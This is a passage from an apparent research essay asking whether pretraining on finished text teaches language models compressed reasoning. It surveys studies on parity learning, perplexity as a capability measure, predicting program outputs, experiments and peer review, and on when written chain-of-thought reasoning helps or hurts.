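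In the second example, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply a list of numbers, each +1 or −1 (*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, 2025). Some training texts gave only the final product, and others gave the running product after every number, which makes each token trivial to predict.

Here, too, one pass has enough steps, since a shallow transformer can count the −1s and check whether the count is even. But partial methods don't help, because knowing 49 of 50 random signs doesn't help predict the product of all 50. A network that has most of the solution still has the full loss of ln 2, so gradient descent has very little signal to follow.

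With 50 numbers and too few worked examples, the models did no better than guessing after nearly 13 million training texts when they always chose the most probable token. The threshold was about one worked example in three, which follows from the hedging. Suppose a quarter of the texts are worked. All of those begin with the first number, and so do half of the unworked ones, by chance. After writing the first number, the model should therefore give a probability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375), or 40%, to continuing with a worked answer and 60% to stopping. Stopping is more probable, so the model stops, and its answer is right half the time. Continuing and stopping are equally likely when exactly a third of the texts are worked.

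The models had learned the worked method perfectly. When Tsilivis and colleagues sampled from the models' probabilities instead, worked answers appeared as often as they had in training, and those answers were right. A short round of reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from chance to 100%. Every worked answer is rewarded but only half of the unworked ones are, so keeping only the correct answers doubles the ratio of worked to unworked, from 1:3 to 2:3. That already puts the worked share at 40%, above the threshold. By the end, the models wrote out all 50 steps and never needed to learn the product in one pass.

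Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern with multiplication, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems. As you would expect from Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, the models learned the written steps and hedged where the text left them out. The researchers attribute the failure to a shortage of training examples, not a lack of layers. When there were only 11 or 12 numbers, long enough pretraining did teach the models to give the product directly.

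Random signs are about the worst case for learning, though, because a partial understanding doesn't help with them, while in an ordinary proof it usually does. These experiments show that training can fail to use a reward for solving a problem, but they don't measure how often that happens with human text.

### The exchange over perplexity

A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 provides some numbers for comparison. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss. A loss of 0.90 nats gives a perplexity of about 2.46, the same uncertainty as an even choice between roughly two and a half tokens. Pachocki considers pretraining the source of the intelligence in modern AI, and most other methods ways of harnessing it.

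OpenAI also published the loss of 13 of its models on held-out code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats per year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 nats per year afterward. The 0.0028 nats from solving every four-way choice equal a month and a half of progress at the earlier rate and less than a week at the later one. So a model could learn to make all these choices correctly without a visible bend in the loss curve.

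Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan used OpenAI's own models as evidence. The figures below are from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

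| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. The first three rows are weak evidence about compressed thinking, because OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to write long chains of thought before answering, and the loss describes the models before that training. Their 22-point spread mostly reflects what reinforcement learning and written reasoning add, rather than how much models with equal losses can differ in one-pass ability.

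Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 is more useful, because neither model was trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5's loss is about 0.027 nats lower and its score is 10 points higher. Open-weight models improved by about 13 points a year in the period Ivanov studied in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, so 10 points is roughly nine months of progress at that pace. Solving all the four-way choices would account for only a tenth of the 0.027-nat difference. That difference could therefore include a very important ability, or it could come entirely from better guesses about names and formatting, and we can't tell which from the average loss.

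Ivanov's main result statistically separates the two sources of progress. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, the capability score rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall. Ivanov also notes that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be arbitrarily capable. Nobody trains models like that in practice, but the example shows that a high loss doesn't prove that a model is incapable either.

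Measurement problems can easily hide differences of this size. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), an article in the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. If a new method divides the same text into 1% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.900 per token becomes 0.909 with no change in the model's ability. That increase of 0.009 is three times the saving from the four-way choices. The article also reprints Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

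Models with lower loss seem to do more in one pass. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) found a strong correlation between the perplexity of pretrained models and what their finished versions can do without written reasoning. This could be because pretraining compresses thought, or because better models know more facts and so have less to work out. To separate these explanations, we would need to measure the loss at decision tokens alone, sorted by how much work each decision requires.

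## What if the authors used compilers, experiments and reviewers?

Authors do more than think. Programmers run their code and fix what fails, scientists do experiments, and journals send papers to reviewers who ask for changes. So even a model with unlimited time to think would sometimes lack information the author got this way.

### Missing computation and missing information

The program and its input determine the result of a compilation or test run, so a predictor that has both could in principle calculate the result itself if it had enough computation.

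An experiment adds information from outside. No amount of thought about the design of a drug trial will reveal that 14 of the 60 patients got better. An ideal predictor could use everything ever written about the drug to make a good forecast, but it would still have to spread its probability over several results. (The boundary isn't perfectly sharp. The laws of physics determine the melting point of a new compound, so an unlimited computer might calculate what a chemist has to measure.)

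Reviewers add some of both. When a reviewer points out a gap in a proof, anyone could have found it by thinking hard enough about the manuscript. But manuscripts have many faults, and which ones a reviewer raises depends on the reviewer, whom the text usually doesn't identify. So an ideal predictor could anticipate many of the objections but not the exact review.

The notation from the theory of usable information separates the two ingredients. If Y is the next piece of text and X is what comes before it, then

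H_V(Y | X) = H(Y | X) + [H_V(Y | X) − H(Y | X)]

As before, the left side is the lowest average loss that a predictor in the set V can reach. H(Y | X) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, so it measures missing information, while the difference in brackets measures missing computation. For the output of a program that is on the page, H(Y | X) is zero and the whole loss is missing computation. For a fair coin toss, the whole loss is missing information, and the best a model can do is give each side a probability of one half. Only the difference in brackets can reward a model for compressing an author's work.

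### A function that failed twelve times

Suppose a programmer writes a Python function that reads a log of temperatures and returns the average for each day. It fails its tests twelve times. The thirteenth version passes, and the programmer publishes it:

```python
def daily_means(path):
    days = {}
    with open(path, encoding="utf-8-sig") as f:
        for line in f:
            day, value = line.strip().split(";")
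            if value == "-999":
                continue
            days.setdefault(day, []).append(float(value.replace(",", ".")))
    return {d: sum(v) / len(v) for d, v in days.items()}
```

Each line of the log contains a date and a reading. The function splits the line, skips missing readings, turns the others into numbers and averages them.

| Failed runs | What went wrong | Trace in the final version | What a predictor lacks |
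|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Typing mistakes | None | Nothing |
| 4 | The log separates its columns with semicolons, not commas | `";"` | Information |
| 5 | The log writes decimals with a comma, as in 12,5 | `.replace(",", ".")` | Very little, after the semicolon |
| 6–7 | The first date began with an invisible marker that some programs put at the start of a file | `-sig` | Information |
| 8–9 | The averages were far too low, because the sensor writes −999 when it has no reading | `"-999"` | Information |
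| 10 | The function divided by zero on a day with no valid readings | The check for −999 comes before the line that adds the day | Computation |
| 11–12 | The programmer tried a faster library and gave up on it | None | Nothing |

Five places in the final code show nearly everything the programmer learned about the log from the twelve runs. The final code doesn't show the number of failures, their order or the abandoned library, but the model doesn't have to predict any of those.

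At three of these places, more thought would hardly help. If one function of this kind in 20 needs `-sig`, the best possible forecast gives it a probability of 5%. However deep the network is, its loss is then 3.0 nats in this case and averages 0.20 nats over all such functions. The decimal comma is easier to predict. Countries that write 12,5 often use semicolons to separate columns, so a model trained on many such programs can predict the `replace` after the semicolon.

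Simulating the code helps a model only with the tenth failure. If the function added the day first and checked for −999 afterwards, a day with no valid readings would have an empty list, and the last line would divide by zero. Even here, a model doesn't need to simulate the code, because programmers usually discard bad values as soon as they read them.

If the model's context included the log, it would contain the semicolon, the marker and the −999, and the model would only have to use them. So whether a test run supplies information or only computation depends on what else is in the context.

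### Predicting what a program will do

Some finished text includes a program's output, such as the expected values in a test or the sample output in a manual. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) measured how well models predict such output using *CRUXEval*, a set of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. They had a language model write functions and inputs, ran the functions on those inputs to get the correct outputs, and kept only problems that a good programmer could solve in their head in about a minute. GPT-4 gave the right output 63% of the time when it answered directly and just over 81% of the time when it used a chain of thought.

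One of the functions removes any trailing "a"s from a string and then any trailing "e"s. Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the string ends in "e" and the first step does nothing. GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which would be right if the steps were reversed.

Gu and colleagues also trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on about 140,000 similar functions with their inputs and outputs. Its accuracy caught up with that of GPT-4's direct answers but then levelled off below 70%, even though half of the training examples used functions from the test with different inputs. The model learned only part of the tested skill even when trained directly on it.

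Newer models do very well on these functions if they may reason first, so researchers have moved on to real programs. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each program got two inputs, one of which made it run longer. The models had to predict the final output for both, and for the longer run also the values of certain variables midway through a loop and right after it. They couldn't run any code. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the study:

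| Task | With reasoning | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables midway through the loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables right after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

"Off" was the provider's lowest setting, so it may have allowed a little reasoning. Over all four tasks, the scores were 74.8% with reasoning on and 25.2% with it off. DeepSeek's model fell from 63.8% to 8.6%. The models were given the program and the input in every case, so all the errors come from missing or mistaken computation. Written reasoning prevents many of these errors, but it has limits. On 30 inputs to one long library routine, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got 6 of 120 answers right, and the other models got none.

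Chen and colleagues caution that the longer inputs also change the values and the path through the program, so the drop isn't due to length alone. Predicting the output of a long run also doesn't always take a long calculation. In one of their examples, a loop goes through "01" repeated 501 times, which takes 1,002 rounds, and the correct output is 251,502, or 501 × 502. The same pattern holds for shorter inputs of this kind, so a model that detects it can replace the whole loop with one multiplication.

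*CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on its Code World Model, gives the most direct evidence on whether finished code teaches a model to run programs. Meta's researchers recorded what happened inside more than 120 million Python functions as they ran, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict each executed line and the values of the variables at each step. On Gu and colleagues' functions, the model got 66.6% right when it answered directly, 87.7% when it wrote out the full trace, and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language.

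The researchers also compared 8-billion-parameter models trained with and without the traces. The traces raised accuracy at predicting outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. But they lowered the loss on finished bug fixes written by people only from 0.55 to 0.54, and the models got no better at fixing bugs.

This counts against the argument that predicting finished text forces a model to do its authors' hidden work. The programmers who wrote those fixes presumably ran their code many times, but a model that had become much better at running code predicted the fixes hardly any better. So this skill seems to help only a little in predicting finished code. But even an important skill may barely change the average loss, and because the figures are rounded to two decimals, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.02.

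A trace is also easier to predict than an output, because it splits the calculation into small steps. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) tested Meta's model on a version of the cup problem in which commands in a program rearrange the values of five variables. When the model had to write both the next command and the resulting values, it did badly on lists of more than 64 commands. The usual mistake was copying a command incorrectly, which made every later state wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct commands, the model still had 90% accuracy after 128 of them.

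### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, the best-known test of whether models can predict the results of experiments. For each of 200 abstracts from the 2023 Journal of Neuroscience, neuroscientists wrote a second version with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". The task is to pick the real abstract.

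Luo and colleagues calculated the perplexity of both versions of each abstract and counted the one with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. So the test uses the same measure as pretraining, with no chain of thought. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Even among the 20% of participants who reported the most expertise on an abstract, accuracy was only 66.2%.

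The models must have used the background and methods as well, because they did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered results. If they had picked out false results without predicting anything, by noticing less natural wording for instance, they wouldn't have needed the rest of the abstract. They also did worse when Luo and colleagues mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, so a general neuroscience context wasn't enough.

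The models might also have read the papers before. To check this, Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A text that is hard to compress but has a low perplexity has probably been memorized. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't. However, the check failed to distinguish articles that some models had certainly trained on from articles they hadn't, so it might miss a preprint that a model read once, even though it can detect a speech that appears on thousands of web pages. More reassuringly, the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have had a preprint in the training data.

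The strongest control was to train new models on known data, as Luo, Sun and Love (2024) did in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*. They trained a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, so it couldn't have seen the answers. It scored 63%, the same as the experts, and a 774-million-parameter version scored 72%.

These models are small enough to largely rule out memorization as the explanation, but their size also makes it implausible that they simulate the experiments. The smaller one has only 12 layers and was trained from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens. It more likely learned regularities, such as which brain regions usually appear with which tasks and whether a drug usually increases or decreases a behaviour. Experts rely on such regularities too, but they have read far fewer papers. The abstracts that were difficult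 for the models also tended to differ from those that were difficult for the experts. The correlation in difficulty averaged 0.75 between two models, compared with 0.15 between a model and the experts.

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 on the same papers with every character in reverse order. The reversed models did as well on BrainBench as the normal ones. They processed an abstract's conclusion before its methods, so they can't have predicted the result from the study's design. Normal models might still do this. The probability of a whole abstract is mathematically the same whichever end you start from, so two models could reach similar scores by quite different calculations.

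Choosing between two results is also much easier than predicting one. In *SciPredict* (2026), Sehwag, Lau and colleagues collected 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments from papers that appeared after March 2025. Some were multiple choice, and others required a number or a description. Fifteen models got 14% to 26% of the questions right, and experts got about 20%.

The experts were much better than the models at judging which results they had enough information to predict. Their accuracy was about 5% on experiments whose results they thought couldn't be predicted without running them, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% however predictable they rated the result in words. On BrainBench, researchers took the models' confidence directly from the probabilities, and it did track accuracy.

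### Predicting AI research

Experiments in AI are easier to study because researchers can run many of them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked language models which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 and the other standard models did about as well as guessing. After training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool to look up earlier papers, GPT-4.1 got 77% of 1,585 newer pairs right. On 45 pairs about language processing, it beat the majority vote of five experts by 64.4% to 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs.

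Each pair came from a single paper, and papers usually report that the new method beats the old ones, so a model could do well by picking whichever idea sounds newer. Wen and colleagues split the pairs by whether the newer or the older idea had won, and found similar accuracy in both groups. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make the system more likely to choose them, though it slightly favoured longer descriptions. Memory of the results can't explain its score of 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas, but that score is well below 77%.

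The training also worked only when the model learned to give the winner directly. When Wen and colleagues trained it on its own reasoning that had ended in the right answer, accuracy stayed at 48%. They suspect the reasoning was poor, because the model was nearly guessing when it wrote it. The successful version seems to have learned to recognise promising ideas, much as the small GPT-2 learned what neuroscience results tend to look like.

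Models had improved a lot by October 2026. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs and tested every change. They then asked five recent models to predict the new scores from the code and a description of the change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49).

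Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large effects. On average, Opus 5.5 predicted only 0.61 points of change for each point of actual change. But a good forecaster should underestimate large effects, because if you can't tell which ideas will be big successes, your best forecast for each of them is a moderate gain. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, this slope equals R², which was 0.49 for Opus 5.5. Its forecasts were therefore slightly too bold, as were those of the other four models.

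More computation improved the forecasts. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on over 2,600 records of real AI experiments. Giving models lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the results by 0.27. Across 13 models, these lessons could improve the ranking more than switching to a different model or reasoning for longer. So the models lacked some knowledge that people had to get by running experiments.

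### Predicting reviewers

A published paper rarely includes its reviews, but they still affect its text, perhaps by prompting an extra control experiment or a more cautious claim. Because machine-learning conferences such as ICLR publish scores and decisions, most attempts to predict reviewers focus on those rather than on changes to the text.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) compares three models' scores for 504 ICLR papers with those of the human reviewers. For each paper, the researchers set one human reviewer aside and measured how close that reviewer and each model came to the other reviewers' average score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 0.882 and the human reviewers got 0.835.

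This doesn't mean the model judges papers better. Individual reviewers give very high and very low scores, so a model that always gave an average score would do well on this measure without reading the papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports that models do use a narrower part of the scale than people. Acceptance decisions are a better test. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the accepted one higher about 71% of the time, better than chance but far from reliable.

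Other models did worse. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT-5 gave ICLR papers an average score of 6.8, while human reviewers gave them 4.3. *Paper Circle* (2026) tested four open-weight models on only 50 papers and found that correlations between their scores and human scores were mostly below 0.25.

Even a perfect reader of manuscripts couldn't predict every decision, because reviewers disagree and the manuscript doesn't show which ones the paper will get. According to a figure cited by Wen and colleagues, reviewers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, another large machine-learning meeting, agreed on 75.8% of decisions. Some of the disagreement comes from reviewers who read too quickly, and some from differences in taste.

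Models may be better at predicting what a whole field will think of a paper than what a few reviewers will. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) reports that models' scores correlated more strongly with citations over the following five years than with the reviewers' scores. But a paper with five years of citations is old enough that its success may appear in the models' training data.

There is less evidence on revisions, but Meta's comparison provides some, because a bug fix is a revision of a program. Before the researchers added any traces, they added records of pull requests, in which programmers propose changes to a project. This lowered the loss on human bug fixes from 0.64 to 0.55, about nine times as much as the traces did. Having seen other revisions apparently helped the model predict how people will revise code much more than being able to run the code did.

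## Which tasks does written reasoning help?

Written reasoning roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score at predicting the output of programs. It makes little difference on many other tasks, and on some it makes answers worse. A model that answers directly has to find its answer in about one forward pass, so comparing direct answers with reasoned ones roughly shows which kinds of thinking fit into a pass.

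### Gains in mathematics and logic

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers. Those papers contained 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a simple program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

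They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. They prompted each model to think step by step and, separately, to answer immediately, and checked that the direct answers came early in the output. Step-by-step prompting raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and up to 41.6 points on the harder MATH set. The two prompts did about equally well on common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, step-by-step prompting raised scores overall, but up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

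Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models turn each mathematics problem into a short Python program, then either state the result at once, work through the program in writing, or pass it to a Python interpreter. Having the program usually accounted for only a small part of the gain. Working through it helped much more, and the interpreter did best in most cases. So even with a correct plan written out, the models often couldn't do the calculation in one pass.

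### Models trained to reason at length

The models in that study were prompted to write out their reasoning. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and researchers can switch the reasoning off in many of these models to test the same network with and without it.

Written reasoning still helps greatly on hard formal problems. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) reports that every Qwen3 model scored 20% or less on its difficult reasoning tasks with reasoning off, while models that reasoned did far better. Qwen3 models wrote around 1,400 to 1,600 tokens of reasoning even on the benchmark's simple questions. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) says those questions cover 72 domains, mostly simple facts and general knowledge, where reasoning brings little or no benefit.

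Results elsewhere are mixed. On the actuarial exam questions of *ActuBench* (2026), reasoning raised the scores of six models by an average of about 3.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 85% to 98%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 2 points. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 12 models that accept images, with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised scores by 13.9 points on a colour-counting task and lowered them by 8.9 on a task about volume, and the average over all tasks rose by only 0.9. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can work out what other people believe. Reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on one benchmark and worse in every pairing on another. For sentiment analysis, *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that reasoning improved the recognition of fine-grained emotions in 12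 of 14 comparisons but often made simpler classifications worse.

Factual recall is the clearest exception to the 2024 pattern. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two Gemini models and Qwen3-32B on questions that mostly required a single fact. Reasoning made the models more likely to answer correctly. In some cases, it nearly doubled the share of questions they got right at least once in up to 100 tries. Questions that needed several steps didn't benefit more than the others.

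For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model that list, minus the statement that revealed the answer. The model answered correctly again, but it failed when they replaced the list with meaningless text of similar length. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise argues that reasoning mostly helps models find facts they have already stored.

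Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code doesn't seem to have made models especially good at this kind of recall. GPT-OSS-20B thinks step by step by default, but *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling it to do so still raised its recall by 1.1 to 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions. The same instruction lowered three models' accuracy on MATH.

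### More consecutive steps

One explanation, which underlies the theorems on chain of thought, is that written tokens let a model take more consecutive steps. This explanation is the closest to the argument about finished text, and the Python experiment fits it, since the models mainly needed help carrying out steps in order.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measured how much of a network's depth each token uses. They converted each layer's output into a provisional prediction and recorded the first layer where it came close to the final one. In an answer by the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B, the predictions for words such as "and" and "is" settled in early layers, while those for tokens after "+" or "=" settled in late ones. The result of the calculation, 13, settled late when the model first wrote it, but in gradually earlier layers as the model repeated it. This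 is what you would expect if writing down a result saves the model from calculating it again, though a single answer is only an illustration.

Some of the benefit comes from extra parallel computation, which filler tokens can provide without adding consecutive steps. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with reasoning off, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less. The benefit of repeating it stopped growing at about 2,000 tokens on the first set and never matched that of real reasoning.

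### Connecting facts from separate texts

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute the benefit to how training data is arranged. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but a page about a country seldom describes its capital's climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital therefore has to connect two facts that it rarely saw together. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, each step is familiar. In symbols, where A is what you know, C is what you want to know, and A affects C only through B,

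P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A)

The model may have good estimates of both probabilities on the right without ever having learned the one on the left.

To test this, Prystawski and colleagues built artificial worlds of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, some of which influenced others. Each training text gave the values of a small cluster of neighbouring variables, and certain pairs never appeared in the same text. A 10-layer transformer then had to predict one member of such a pair from the other. It did much better if it first wrote out values for the variables in between, which it usually chose correctly by itself. Writing out values for irrelevant variables didn't help. The model needed no steps for pairs that had appeared together in training, because its direct predictions were already almost perfect. When each training text instead covered nearly all the variables, writing out steps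 made no substantial difference.

So written steps can help even where depth isn't the problem, since ten layers are probably enough to follow a short chain of links. The experiment also suggests that a model can learn to skip steps if it reads enough finished texts that go from A to C without mentioning B, because A and C then appear together. However, a model trained on nearly complete texts, with no pairs kept apart, needed over three times as much training to match the accuracy that the other model reached by learning local links and writing out the steps.

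### Several small choices

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering a question as choosing among N possible answers. They estimate the error of a direct choice as

error(direct) ≈ c N^(2/d) D^(−1/d)

where D is the number of training examples, d is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary, and c is a constant. With more possible answers, the model has fewer examples of each and has to draw finer distinctions between them, and each of these effects contributes a factor of N^(1/d). If the model instead makes a series of choices among m₁, m₂, … options, the errors add up:

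error(chain) ≈ c (m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + …) D^(−1/d)

Suppose a model has to choose one of 1,024 lemmas, and d is 6, so that each error grows with the cube root of the number of options. Leaving out the factors that are the same in every case gives these errors:

| How the model chooses | Calculation | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| One choice among 1,024 | 1,024^(1/3) | 10.1 |
| Two choices among 32 | 2 × 32^(1/3) | 6.3 |
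| Five choices among 4 | 5 × 4^(1/3) | 7.9 |
| Ten choices among 2 | 10 × 2^(1/3) | 12.6 |

Choosing one of 32 areas of mathematics first, and then one of 32 lemmas within it, cuts the error by more than a third compared with choosing a lemma directly. Ten yes-or-no choices are worse than choosing directly, because each step can introduce another mistake. With only 8 lemmas, writing out three yes-or-no choices raises the error from 2.0 for a direct choice to 3.8.

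These conclusions depend heavily on d. By the formula, two equal steps beat a direct choice only when N is greater than 2^d. This threshold is 64 in the example, but over a million if d is 20. For language, d is hard to measure. The derivation also gives only upper limits on the errors, so the comparison assumes that both limits are about equally close to the actual errors.

Nadgir and colleagues found the predicted pattern in small transformers trained on artificial tasks, where extra steps hurt when each choice had few options and helped when it had many. Larger models usually made the fewest errors on mathematics problems when their reasoning was of moderate length, though the researchers don't consider this proof of an optimal length.

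A math word problem can involve a long calculation, an unfamiliar combination of facts and many possible answers at once, so the big gains from written reasoning on GSM8K don't show which of these matters most.

### Tasks where writing does harm

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where written reasoning makes models less accurate. They drew on psychology research into tasks that people do worse when they think in words. In one task, models saw examples of strings from an artificial grammar, but not its rules, and judged whether new strings fit. GPT-4o got 94% right when it answered directly and 62.5% with a chain of thought. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, scored up to 36.3 points below GPT-4o's direct answers.

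Liu and colleagues also asked six models to recognize a face among several others. All six did worse with a chain of thought (GPT-4o fell from 64% to 51.2%), although one of the drops was small enough to be chance. Their explanation is that words are too coarse to describe the differences between faces, so a model that relies on its own description loses detail that was in the image.

In a third task, models had to learn which of two categories each of ten vehicles belonged to, going through the list repeatedly with feedback. One feature predicted the category 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had its own colour, so a model could get every answer right by remembering the category for each colour. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to learn the categories when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. The written reasoning probably led it towards the 80% rule, although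 the correct answers were already in its context.

Deliberation also makes people worse at three other tasks, but a chain of thought didn't harm models as clearly on those. For example, people choose worse apartments when they deliberate over dozens of facts they saw for a second each. A model can look up every fact again, and most of the models chose better with a chain of thought.

*The Curse of CoT* (2025) found a similar weakness in tasks where a model has to infer a pattern from examples. Across nine benchmarks, direct answers scored 5.1 points higher on average than answers with written reasoning, and the difference grew with the number of examples. Attention can compare many examples in parallel within a pass, so a model may use a pattern that it can't describe.

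*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense unrelated to the neuroscience test of the same name, suggests that reasoning can also replace a good first answer with a bad one. False facts in the reasoning are one way this happens. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in its reasoning was correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, which could explain some of the gap, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a difference when they compared answers to the same question.

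Written reasoning may not help on tasks that a model already does almost perfectly. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as recognizing palindromes. Gemma 4 31B did equally well with and without reasoning on four tasks that it almost always got right. Qwen3.6-27B got worse at palindromes when it reasoned.

Some of the apparent harm from written reasoning is more likely caused by training on formal problems. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) asked models whether "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Formal logic accepts this inference, but most people reject it. Reasoning models nearly always accepted it. On inferences where logic and everyday judgement disagree, ordinary models built from the same pretrained networks were often closer to everyday judgement,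 even though they also wrote out their steps. It's also debatable whether the reasoning models were wrong.

Longer reasoning is also often associated with worse results. Chen, Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.59 between length and accuracy across eight model variants and four difficult benchmarks. But a model may write more because it is stuck, so the correlation doesn't show that cutting its reasoning short would help.

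### What the gains imply about a single pass

Pretraining exposes models to vast amounts of mathematics, including many answers without working. If a model still does far better on word problems when it writes out the steps, it hasn't learned from finished text to do that reasoning in one forward pass. The same applies to GPT-5.6 Sol when it executes programs. This is evidence against the strong form of the compressed-thought argument, at least for calculations of that length and for the models tested.

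A result is harder to interpret when written steps don't help. The task may need few consecutive steps, the model may lack a fact that reasoning can't supply, or it may have learned a shortcut that replaces the work, as Prystawski and colleagues' transformer did for pairs of variables it had seen together. Only the shortcut would count as compressed thinking, and only if people have to think the problem through. Researchers can distinguish these cases when they control the training data, but not by comparing scores with and without written steps on a public benchmark.

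A gain on test questions also doesn't translate directly into better prediction of human text, because authors often include the working that test questions leave out. Nadgir and colleagues found that the entropy of Qwen3-32B's predictions on worked GSM8K solutions was about a tenth of that on Wikipedia text. When the model had to give the answer immediately, it was about as uncertain as on Wikipedia. So the step that is hardest in the test may add very little to the loss on a worked solution. When an author omits the working, better reasoning might lead the model to predict a better lemma than the one the author used, which would raise its loss.

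## How far can models get without writing out their reasoning?

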